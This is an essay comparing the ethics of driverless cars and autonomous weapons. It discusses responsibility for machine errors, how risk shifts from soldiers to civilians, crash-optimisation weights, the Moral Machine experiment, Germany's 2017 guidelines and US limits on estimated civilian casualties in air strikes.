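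Simpson and Müller (2015) reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that the commanders and politicians who deploy the weapon are responsible for what it does, even if they cannot predict it. Similarly, Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, abducted and armed children, and he is responsible for the people they killed even though the children could make some choices of their own. An adult who lets a learner drive alone is also responsible for what happens.

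But someone can be responsible without being to blame. Simpson and Müller give the example of a malaria drug that makes some patients hallucinate. If regulators accept one such case in 1,000, a single patient's hallucinations do not show that anything has gone wrong. The manufacturer is responsible for selling a drug it knows can do harm, but nobody is to blame as long as the rate stays that low.

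The same would apply to a drone that regulators allowed to err in 1% of its engagements. An investigator could not tell from one farmer's death whether anyone was at fault and would need the drone's whole record. In practice, then, Simpson and Müller's reply requires the kind of inspection that armies now avoid.

Dombrovszki argues that philosophers apply a double standard when they try to solve the responsibility gap for driverless cars but treat it as a reason to ban autonomous weapons. He is right that the problem is the same in both cases, but the institutions differ, because a regulator can take a company's taxis off the road but can't ground an army's drones.

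Human control does not guarantee accountability either. The Pentagon punished nobody for the 2021 Kabul drone strike, although people made every decision in it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests that military robots should be able to respond to blame, which might help them improve, but a bereaved family would probably not regard that improvement as justice.

### Three tests

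These objections have little force against the Phalanx. It shoots at missiles, which have no dignity or right to life, and the crew that switches it on can answer for what it does. Sparrow leaves it out of his definition of an autonomous weapon because its behaviour is so predictable. A similar system can misidentify a crewed aircraft and kill the people aboard, as the Patriot did in 2003, but it was not built to kill them.

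All the objections apply to the drone that hunts people. Even if it made half as many mistakes as soldiers do, people would have different conditions for accepting it, depending on which view they hold.

| What matters most | What would justify using the drone |
|---|---|
| The number of civilian deaths | Any saving, even one life |
| Right reasons (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser) | A saving large enough to outweigh the objection, with no figure given |
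| The permission between soldiers (Skerker and colleagues) | They leave open whether any saving could |
| Respect (Sparrow) | A lower error rate is not enough while people see the weapon as disrespectful |
| Dignity (Heyns) | No saving, if letting a machine decide is wrong in principle |
| Responsibility (Sparrow's 2007 argument) | No saving, unless a person can fairly answer for each killing |
| Responsibility (Simpson and Müller) | A fair distribution of risk, not a particular number of lives |

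People who think that lives saved can outweigh the objection can work out how large the saving must be. Let p be the soldiers' error rate and q the machine's. Suppose that each killing by a machine is worse than the same killing by a soldier, and let w be the size of this extra wrong as a fraction of the wrong of killing a farmer by mistake. If each engagement kills one person and the number of engagements stays the same, the machine is the better choice when

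p − q > w

If soldiers err in 4% of engagements and the machine in 2%, the machine is preferable only if w, the extra wrong in each killing by the machine, is less than 2% as serious as a farmer's death. The machine kills 50 people for each farmer it spares, so someone who thinks these 50 killings together involve an extra wrong as serious as one farmer's death has no reason to prefer it.

The result depends on the difference between the two error rates, not on the percentage reduction that Waymo and other car companies usually quote. If people attack the wrong target in one of every ten strikes, as the Iraq survey suggests, a machine that halves that rate spares one civilian for every 20 people it kills. If careful soldiers make a mistake only once in 1,000 engagements, halving their error rate spares one for every 2,000.

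## Who bears the risk when the driver or the soldier is removed?

A machine that lowers the total number of deaths can still make some people less safe. In an invented example, fighting in a town would kill ten of an army's soldiers and ten civilians. The army could send autonomous weapons instead of soldiers, and it could use them in two ways.

| Option | Soldiers killed | Civilians killed | Total |
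|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers enter the town | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Machines fire from a distance | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Machines go close and check | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A machine that fires from a distance saves five lives overall, but five more civilians die. A machine that goes close makes both soldiers and civilians safer. The argument from cars is that human control leads to more civilian deaths, so its defenders have to show that real weapons would work like the machines that go close. If civilian deaths stayed at ten, more soldiers would still die under a human-control mandate, which would be a serious but different objection to it.

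### Shared risk on the road

Most people on the road both impose risk and bear it. Someone who drives to work may cross the street on foot at lunchtime. Nearly everyone benefits from deliveries and ambulances, and citizens can vote for the officials who set the rules. People who never drive are a partial exception. For example, cars can kill a child on a bicycle, who poses little danger to the people inside them.

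Waymo's figures suggest that driverless cars also make people outside the car safer, although the cars could in principle protect their passengers at those people's expense. Waymo had 82 to 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists than human drivers would have had. These groups account for about 13% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 20% for human drivers, so they benefited slightly more than people in cars did. Trips without passengers can't explain this result, because an empty car can injure a pedestrian as easily as a full one.

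Simpson and Müller use the animals from *The Wind in the Willows* to imagine a less fair road. Only Toads own cars, while Rats, Badgers and Moles always walk. The walkers face a new danger that they never agreed to, and they get nothing from the Toads' trips. Civilians are in a similar position when a foreign army sends machines into their town. They can't vote out the army's government, or take away the army's permit as California took away Cruise's. Some may want that army to win, but that doesn't mean they agreed to the risk.

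### Safer soldiers and more dead civilians

In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO kept its pilots safe by having them bomb from above the range of Serbian anti-aircraft fire. No American died in combat, but the pilots could not identify targets as accurately from that height. McMahan (2010) argues in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants* that NATO killed more civilians than it would have by flying lower and sending ground troops. The dead included ethnic Albanians, the people NATO had intervened to protect. He is probably right about the altitude, but a ground invasion might have killed many civilians too.

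The sociologist Martin Shaw calls this style of fighting "risk-transfer war" in *Risk-Transfer Militarism and the Legitimacy of War After Iraq* and describes a "militarism of small massacres" as one of its central features.

Armies have a duty to protect their soldiers. Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that commanders must not expose soldiers to deadly risk if they could achieve the same good goal equally well without it. If a robot can defuse a bomb as well as a person, it is wrong to send the person. But this duty holds only when other things are equal, so it doesn't justify saving ten soldiers by killing five more civilians. In a statement quoted in First Things' *Drone Use Is or at Least Can Be Moral* (2012), Strawser called drones morally preferable "if they are capable of being more discriminate" than less precise weapons that put their operators in more danger.

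This is a good argument for remotely piloted drones, but it gives little reason to remove the remote pilot, who is already far from the fighting. Strawser can therefore consistently defend remote drones and object to autonomous weapons, as he does in his work with Purves and Jenkins.

*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) extends the duty to remote pilots. Killing people remotely can harm pilots psychologically, and those who make mistakes may have to live with the guilt. If autonomous weapons could reliably obey the laws of war, fewer young people would suffer this harm and guilt, and others, such as defence contractors, would be responsible for mistakes. Sparing pilots psychological harm is a real benefit, but blaming a contractor instead doesn't help the victim, and a pilot who fears making a terrible mistake may look more carefully before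 firing.

### Should soldiers accept risk to protect civilians?

Israel's war in Gaza in the winter of 2008–2009 started a dispute about how much danger soldiers must accept. According to McMahan, the war killed more than 1,000 Palestinians, most of them civilians by most accounts, and ten Israeli soldiers, four of whom were killed by friendly fire. Many Israelis believed that the philosopher Asa Kasher and the general Amos Yadlin had influenced the army's conduct. Their guidelines for fighting terrorism rank the safety of a state's soldiers above that of uninvolved foreign civilians in places the state doesn't control, but below that of civilians in places it does.

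Kasher and Yadlin defended this view in a letter to The New York Review of Books. They argued that a soldier is a "citizen in uniform", often a conscript, and that the state needs a justification for risking his life. In their view, the state has special duties to its citizens and to others under its control, but not to everyone on a foreign battlefield. They agreed that an army must accept burdens to spare civilians, and pointed out that Israel had made more than 150,000 warning phone calls. But they thought an army could accept such burdens without putting its soldiers in danger.

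The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer objected that the doctrine "erodes the distinction between combatants and noncombatants" (quoted in South Jerusalem's *Ghosts of Gaza*, 2009). They proposed that an army should take the same care around foreign civilians as it would around its own citizens. They imagined the Lebanese group Hezbollah seizing Manara, an Israeli kibbutz. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* explains that, in their view, the harm Israel would accept to its own citizens held captive there should also be the limit for harm to foreigners.

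Kasher and Yadlin answered that Manara is under Israel's control, so police rules would apply there and no harm to bystanders would be acceptable. Margalit and Walzer replied that an army has no effective control over a place it is still attacking. They also doubted that phone calls were enough. American forces in Vietnam had warned civilians to leave "free fire zones", but some always stayed because they were old or ill, or caring for someone who was. Margalit and Walzer argued that an army has to find out who is still there, which usually puts soldiers at risk. If fighters shoot from the roof of a building, soldiers should try to get close enough to see who is inside or to aim at the fighters directly, rather than call in artillery to destroy the building.

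McMahan rejects Kasher and Yadlin's argument with an analogy. Suppose McMahan's mother sends him on a dangerous errand and tells him to protect himself even if this harms bystanders. She has a duty to protect him, but her instructions can't give him a right to harm other people. A state's duty to its soldiers can't give them such a right either. The analogy is convincing, but it doesn't settle how much risk soldiers must accept. According to Margalit and Walzer's tradition, they must accept some extra risk up to a limit, though its supporters disagree about where that limit is.

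### Killing without being in danger

Some critics think removing the soldier also wrongs the enemy's fighters. In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), the legal scholar Paul Kahn argues that soldiers may kill enemies who have personally done nothing wrong because each endangers the other, so both act in self-defence. An army that faces no danger loses this justification. Kahn concludes that its wars must become more like policing, with different rules about when to shoot and different institutions to control the use of force.

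Police normally may not kill a sleeping suspect they could arrest, and they are allowed to cause far less harm to bystanders than soldiers are. If similar rules applied to a hunting drone, it could rarely attack anyone, and the farmer in the field would be much safer.

Kaempf, in *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*, applies the argument to American wars since 1991. He quotes a claim that the 1991 Gulf War saved almost 300 American soldiers' lives, because car accidents and murders made staying at home more dangerous for young men. Kaempf accepts that the sides in a war have hardly ever been perfectly equal and that every army tries to put the enemy in more danger than itself. He requires only some mutual risk across the war as a whole.

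It is hard to say how much risk would be enough. An army could also satisfy the requirement by exposing its soldiers to danger that makes nobody safer. Kahn's argument therefore supports stricter limits on the stronger side better than it supports keeping soldiers in danger. It also applies to remotely piloted drones, and it has little force when both sides' drones are killing soldiers, as in Ukraine.

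### What risk to civilians is fair?

Simpson and Müller compare a weapon's mistakes with a drug's side effects. They think regulators should set a tolerance level for the weapon, as engineers do for a bridge. The tolerance level is how reliable the weapon must be, given its cost, its value and who would suffer if it failed.

The obvious objection is that people choose to cross a bridge, while civilians never agree to the weapon's use. Simpson and Müller answer by comparing ways of reducing a risk, some of which come from the philosopher James Lenman. In their example, twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death.

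| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| Reduce everyone's risk equally | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| Endanger a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Reduce everyone's risk unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 |

Endangering a minority leads to fewer deaths than reducing everyone's risk equally, but it makes life five times as dangerous for a million people to make others safer. Simpson and Müller think each person is entitled to precautions for their own safety, so nobody could justify this policy to that million. Reducing everyone's risk unequally is different because each person gains, even though some gain more. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons are acceptable if they have the same effect, removing the danger to one side's soldiers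 while reducing the danger to the other side's civilians.

Civilians would still face a new danger, but so do villagers who live below a new dam. If the dam is less likely to drown them than the floods it prevents, they are better off. Simpson and Müller therefore set two conditions:

- The weapon must put civilians at less risk than an army of human soldiers would.
- The risk must be as low as technology allows.

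Machines that fire from a distance fail the first condition, however many soldiers they save. Simpson and Müller leave open whether real weapons would usually pass. They expect the best cases to involve places with few civilians, or targets such as armoured vehicles with a distinctive shape and heat signature. They favour regulating these weapons over banning them.

The second condition may require human control. In the earlier example of the mortar teams, autonomous drones killed ten civilians, while piloted drones with machine warnings killed six. If an army can use the piloted drones, the autonomous ones do not reduce the risk as far as technology allows. The first condition also assumes that soldiers would otherwise fight the same war. If leaders would not have started the war without the machines, the risk to civilians should be compared with their risk in peacetime.

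An average can also hide a higher risk to a minority of civilians. Suppose 1,000 civilians live in a village, and 100 of them are farmers who carry long tools. Soldiers would expose each civilian to a 1% risk of death, so about ten would die. A drone whose classifier often mistakes tools for rifles would expose each farmer to a 5% risk and everyone else to a 0.1% risk, so about six would die. The average risk is lower with the drone, but the farmers face five times the risk they would face from soldiers. By Simpson and Müller's own reasoning, the army should not use this drone until its makers have fixed the classifier.

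### A machine that can afford to wait

Arkin's point that a robot can hold its fire or move closer is also the best reply to the worry about shifting risk, because danger to soldiers is one cause of civilian deaths. An uncrewed aircraft could have flown lower over Kosovo. A robot could enter the building in Margalit and Walzer's example and look inside before anyone called for artillery. Kasher and Yadlin should agree, since they wanted to keep the soldier back to protect his life, and a robot has no life to protect. A machine that can get a closer view can make fewer mistakes than a soldier even if its classifier is no better than his eyes.

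Whether commanders will risk a drone to spare civilians depends partly on its price. Suppose 100 attacks from a distance wrongly hit ten civilians, while 100 from close up wrongly hit two but lose the army 20 more drones. Sparing those eight civilians costs $20,000 if each drone costs $1,000, but $600 million if each costs $30 million. At the higher price, commanders may protect the drone much as they once protected pilots.

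Who bears the risk also depends on the weapon's design. A small attack drone with a few minutes of battery left can't wait long for a better view. Its makers have to decide whether it then crashes harmlessly or attacks the most likely target it has found. Commanders also have to order it to hold fire when the target is uncertain, even if it is under fire.

Remotely piloted weapons also keep soldiers out of danger. Jones (2020), in *Top Myths and Facts on Human Control of Autonomous Weapons*, points out that soldiers can stay in the loop from a safe distance. The publisher, the Future of Life Institute, supports a human-control mandate. Operators who are safe aren't always careful, as the Kabul strike of 2021 showed, and scholars disagree about whether remote drones have reduced the danger to civilians. But an army can protect its soldiers without giving up human control as long as the radio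 link works. If the link fails, an autonomous drone can stay and keep looking, which helps the people below only if its orders allow it to leave without attacking anyone.

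## Who decides in advance whose lives to risk?

A driver in an emergency and a soldier in a firefight choose on the spot whose lives to risk. When a machine takes over, people in an office settle much of that choice months earlier by deciding how the machine should weigh one danger against another. Militaries already plan many air strikes this way, using a formula to estimate civilian casualties and, in many US campaigns, setting a numerical limit on them.

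### How a car chooses where to crash

A driverless car predicts what nearby people and vehicles will do and compares the paths it could take. Crash optimisation means choosing the path with the least predicted harm. In a simple version, the software gives each path a cost:

cost = sum of (w × p × s) over everyone at risk

Here p is the probability that the path injures a person, s is how severe the injury would be, and w is the weight the designers give to that person's safety. The car takes the path with the lowest cost.

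Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, describe a truck that suddenly heads towards a driverless car carrying five passengers. The car can escape onto the pavement, where an elderly man is walking. The table adds invented numbers and a third path along the edge of the lane.

| Path | Expected passenger deaths | Expected pedestrian deaths | Cost if everyone counts equally | Cost if the pedestrian counts double |
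|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in the lane | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Brake and move to the edge of the lane | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Drive onto the pavement | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

If the car drives onto the pavement, it has a 30% chance of hitting the pedestrian, who would then have a 50% chance of dying, so the expected number of pedestrian deaths is 0.15. The car takes this option if its designers count everyone equally, but stays at the edge of the lane if they count the pedestrian double because he gets nothing from the car's trip.

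Such weights matter in ordinary driving too. A car that gives a cyclist more room moves closer to oncoming traffic. Robert Sparrow pointed out that companies could already make very safe cars by limiting them to 20 km/h, so any higher speed trades some safety for time, according to InDaily's *Designed to kill?* (2015). He also imagined a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Software that minimises deaths would hit the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive, and so penalise the one who took more care.

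Some newer driving software learns from examples instead of following a formula that engineers wrote. Its makers still influence its decisions through the examples they choose and the behaviour they reward, but they may be unable to say how much weight it gives to a pedestrian's safety.

### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes the largest attempt to find out whom the public wants driverless cars to spare. Visitors to the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016, saw a driverless car that could not avoid killing one of two groups, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each session had 13 scenarios, which varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age and sex, and whether they were crossing legally. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

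Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They had weaker preferences for sparing women, athletic people and people of high status.

Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three groups with similar answers:

- The Western group includes North America and much of Europe.
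- The Eastern group includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and had a much weaker preference for sparing the young.
- The Southern group includes Latin America, France and some places with French influence. It had a stronger preference for sparing the young, women and the fit, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets.

Visitors from countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of people who crossed illegally. Those from more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more.

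Awad and colleagues warned policymakers not to treat the results as the final word, because people chose for themselves whether to take part. They also admitted that the scenarios were unrealistic, since there was never any doubt about who everyone was or who would die.

Some philosophers think such dilemmas are a distraction. Webber (2019), in *Driverless cars*, reports that engineers consider stopping the safest response in any emergency, and argues that whether to ban human driving is the more important question. Stopping is a good general rule, but it doesn't settle how fast the car should have been going or how much room it should have left.

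### Why a crash is not a trolley problem

The scenarios resemble the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Nyholm and Smids argue that the puzzle is a poor model for programming cars. The person at the switch is alone, has seconds to act and knows only a few facts. Engineers, lawyers, manufacturers and citizens can spend years negotiating a car's rules and consider anything they find relevant. They also have to decide who is morally and legally responsible for a crash, which the puzzle leaves out.

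The most important difference is that the car can only estimate the truck's weight, the grip of the road and whether the pedestrian will jump aside. Many people would refuse to save five passengers by an action certain to kill the pedestrian, but Nyholm and Smids think many would accept a 1% risk of his death. The Moral Machine did not include such risks, so its results are better evidence of which deaths would anger the public than of what weights a car should use.

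### Germany's rules

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) wrote 20 rules for such cars. Its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Several of the rules concern unavoidable crashes:

- Cars must put human life above animals and property.
- They must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution.
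- Programming that generally reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable, but nobody may offset one victim against another.
- People who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who do not.

The commission also held that nobody can program a car to choose between one life and another in a way that is ethically beyond question. Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, said in the Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". But if a car always brakes in its lane, someone made that choice in advance too.

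The ban on using personal traits conflicts with the strong preference for sparing the young among Moral Machine participants. It is also hard to obey, because age affects a person's chance of surviving a crash. Suppose the same impact would kill an elderly pedestrian 60% of the time and a younger one 20% of the time. If the car had to hit one of them, software that minimises expected deaths would hit the younger one, even if it wasn't programmed to value the old more. To treat the two alike, the designers would have to use the same injury estimate for both, which would lead to a few more deaths.

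In the truck example, the rule about sacrifice seems to require the car to stay off the pavement, but someone still has to choose a number for how much extra risk to the pedestrian counts as sacrificing him.

Germany's transport ministry announced it would implement the guidelines, according to Foley & Lardner's *German Regulators Craft Guidelines Addressing the Ethical Issues Raised by Driverless Cars*. In 2021 Germany changed its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless cars in approved areas. The Act requires their accident-avoidance systems to give human life the highest priority. If danger to human lives is unavoidable, the Act forbids the systems to weigh people by personal characteristics.

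### How planners estimate civilian casualties

The fullest public description of collateral damage estimation is a 2015 manual from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*. A classified version has since replaced it, but a course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) still lists a casualty worksheet among its materials, so the basic method seems to have survived.

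The procedure has five main steps:

1. Someone identifies the target. If nobody has done so, the process stops.
2. Analysts draw a hazard area around the target or the aim point. Its radius depends on the weapon's effects and on how far the weapon might miss. They begin with one radius that covers almost any non-nuclear US weapon, and look for homes, schools and other protected places inside it.
3. If they find any, they try to shrink the area. They can choose a smaller or more accurate weapon, move the aim point, change the direction of attack, or delay the fuse so that the bomb explodes underground or inside the target.
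4. If civilians are still inside the area, analysts estimate how many the strike would kill or injure.
5. They compare the result with the limit for the campaign. If it is higher, they refer the strike to a more senior commander or official.

The edge of the hazard area reflects a judgment about acceptable risk. In the early stages, it marks the distance at which an unprotected person standing in the open has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. A person just outside the area can therefore face a nearly one in ten chance of a serious wound even when the estimate is "low".

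The casualty formula for each building is

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet / 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

A building's casualty factor is 1 if any part of it lies in the inner half of the hazard radius, and usually 0.25 if only the outer half reaches it. As an example with invented figures, suppose an army wants to bomb a weapons store near a workshop and a block of flats.

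| Building | Affected floor area | People per 1,000 sq ft (day / night) | Casualty factor | Expected casualties by day | Expected casualties by night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 2,000 sq ft | 4 / 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Flats | 5,000 sq ft | 2 / 6 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Total, rounded up | | | | 11 | 8 |

If the limit is ten, the local commander can approve the strike at night but not by day. If the limit is five, the decision goes to a higher authority day or night.

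### What the estimate leaves out

The formula is applied after someone has identified the target, so it cannot detect a misidentification. A footnote in the manual attributes most collateral damage incidents to misidentified targets. If analysts mistake a school for a naval building, as in Minab, the estimate leaves out the children inside.

Hathaway and Khan discuss similar cases in *"Mistakes" in War* (2024). In 1999 an American bomber destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the crew had an outdated map and believed they were attacking a Yugoslav military supply office. In 2015 a US gunship killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. According to the military's investigation, nobody involved knew it was a hospital.

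The method also leaves out weapon malfunctions, unpredictable passers-by, and explosives at the target that the bomb sets off. In March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul ignited explosives that ISIS had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. Defense Daily reports that the officer who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside, and that bad weather had prevented video surveillance for the previous two days.

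Population figures can also be badly out of date. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that his team had used old census data. If refugees had tripled the number of people in the flats in the example, the expected number of casualties at night would be 23, but analysts using the old figures would still report eight.

### How the limits changed

The limit is officially called the non-combatant casualty cutoff value. A former senior military lawyer told BuzzFeed News, for *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, that it is "a way of deciding who can approve the attack" rather than the number of civilians that soldiers may lawfully kill.

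The limits were usually secret, so most published figures, including those in Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016), come from leaks and unnamed officials.

| Campaign | Reported limit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | 30 | BuzzFeed News and Defense Daily |
| Iraq, during the troop surge that began in 2007 | Up to 26 for some targets | Military Times |
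| Afghanistan, during the surge around 2010 | 9, or as low as 1 | Military Times and BuzzFeed News respectively |
| War against ISIS, early 2015 | 0 | BuzzFeed News |
| War against ISIS, by early 2016 | 5, or up to 10 in some areas | BuzzFeed News and Military Times respectively |
| From 2018 | The Pentagon stops using the limits | Defense Daily |

The figures for the same war may differ because the limit varied with the place and the value of the target. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who helped run the war against ISIS, recalled that the limit was typically zero for a low-level commander but would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden.

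Gersten also described where the limits came from. On the first day of the war in Afghanistan in 2001, an armed drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. A military lawyer stopped the attack because the four people around him might have been civilians, and Omar drove away. Some months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on limits beforehand. A commander with a limit of six could then tell the lawyer that four bystanders were acceptable. On this account, the limits began as a way to make strikes easier to approve.

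### Can a machine judge proportionality?

The car's planner and the strike planner do similar calculations. Both forecast who might be harmed and use weights that someone set in advance. But the car is designed to avoid hurting anyone, while an army accepts civilian deaths it foresees in exchange for a military advantage.

Road planners also accept some deaths in exchange for faster travel. When transport departments decide whether a safer junction is worth building, they put a money value on a small reduction in the risk of death. There is no comparable unit for military advantage. Geoffrey Corn, a former US military lawyer, told BuzzFeed News that there is no table that sets the value of a tank at two civilian casualties or a command post at five.

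A casualty limit cannot fill this gap. Suppose the limit is ten civilian deaths. A strike that would kill one army cook and eight civilians is under the limit but probably disproportionate. A strike that would kill 12 civilians but stop a rocket from hitting a crowded station is over the limit but may be lawful. A machine that only compared each estimate with the limit would allow the first strike and block the second, and could be wrong both times.

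People could give the machine more guidance by scoring each kind of target and fixing how many expected civilian deaths each point can justify. The machine would then compare harm with advantage, but the people who chose the scores would have made the judgment for situations they had never seen. For example, a bridge with a high score can lose its military value overnight if the enemy retreats.

Another method is to train the machine on commanders' past decisions. It might become more consistent than the commanders, and it would not get tired or angry. A very capable model could also consider the wider situation and give reasons that experienced lawyers find persuasive. But testers could measure only how often it agreed with people, because questions of proportionality have no agreed correct answer. Using such a model to challenge a commander's plan would be easier to justify than letting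 it make the decision.

Nobody knows at launch where a hunting drone will attack, so until it has chosen a target, analysts cannot estimate who is in the building next door. If jamming cuts the drone's link, operators also cannot tell it that a ceasefire has begun or that the target no longer matters.

A technique for moving targets in the US manual would help. Analysts draw a circle with the hazard radius around each house or school near the target's likely route, and treat a strike inside any circle as high risk. An army could load these circles into a drone and program it not to attack inside them. It could also program the drone to hold fire whenever its camera detects anyone else near the target. The drone would then follow cautious limits without having to judge proportionality. The army would have to forgo some lawful attacks, and passers-by whom the camera missed would still be in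 danger.

### Does writing the rule down help?

When a limit on civilian casualties is written down, critics have a specific number to challenge. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that the limits forced officials to discuss how many civilian casualties were acceptable. Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, thought that lower limits led to better outcomes for civilians. He may be right, but armies also tend to set lower limits when the fighting is less intense, so the limits may not be the only reason for the better outcomes.

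A limit restrains commanders only if their superiors sometimes refuse to raise it. Gersten said that when he woke the head of Central Command at night to ask for a limit of 15, he was always told to do what he thought best. The Pentagon stopped using the limits in 2018, and a spokesman later told Defense Daily that it had found them neither effective nor useful. France's CICDE (2014), a military doctrine centre, likewise describes its estimation method as support for a decision, not a "restrictive framework".

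A limit on expected civilian deaths per strike is also easy to apply thousands of times. Suppose the limit is five and an army carries out 1,000 strikes, each expected to kill two civilians. None would go to a senior official, although the campaign would be expected to kill 2,000 civilians. Lavender's reported limits of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant show how many deaths a high limit can permit when software supplies the names. A second limit, on total expected deaths, would force a senior official to review the whole campaign.

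Publishing a limit on civilian casualties can help the enemy in war, a problem that hardly arises on the road. A former senior official told BuzzFeed News that once a president promises not to strike when civilians are present, militants will never travel without a woman and a child in the car. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, said that a limit of zero gives groups like ISIS more time to commit atrocities. An army could avoid part of this problem by waiting until after a campaign to publish its limits, along with the predicted and actual casualties.

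The comparison between predictions and results is currently the weakest part of the system. Garlasco said that in more than 20 years he had not seen the Pentagon reconcile the two. The Pentagon replied that statistics on how well its software reduces casualties were generally impractical. Larry Lewis of CNA disagreed, because he had found differences between predicted and actual harm. Defense Daily also reports the argument that correcting the model could let commanders attack more freely where it predicts too many casualties, and show them that their strikes are more dangerous than they thought where it predicts too few.
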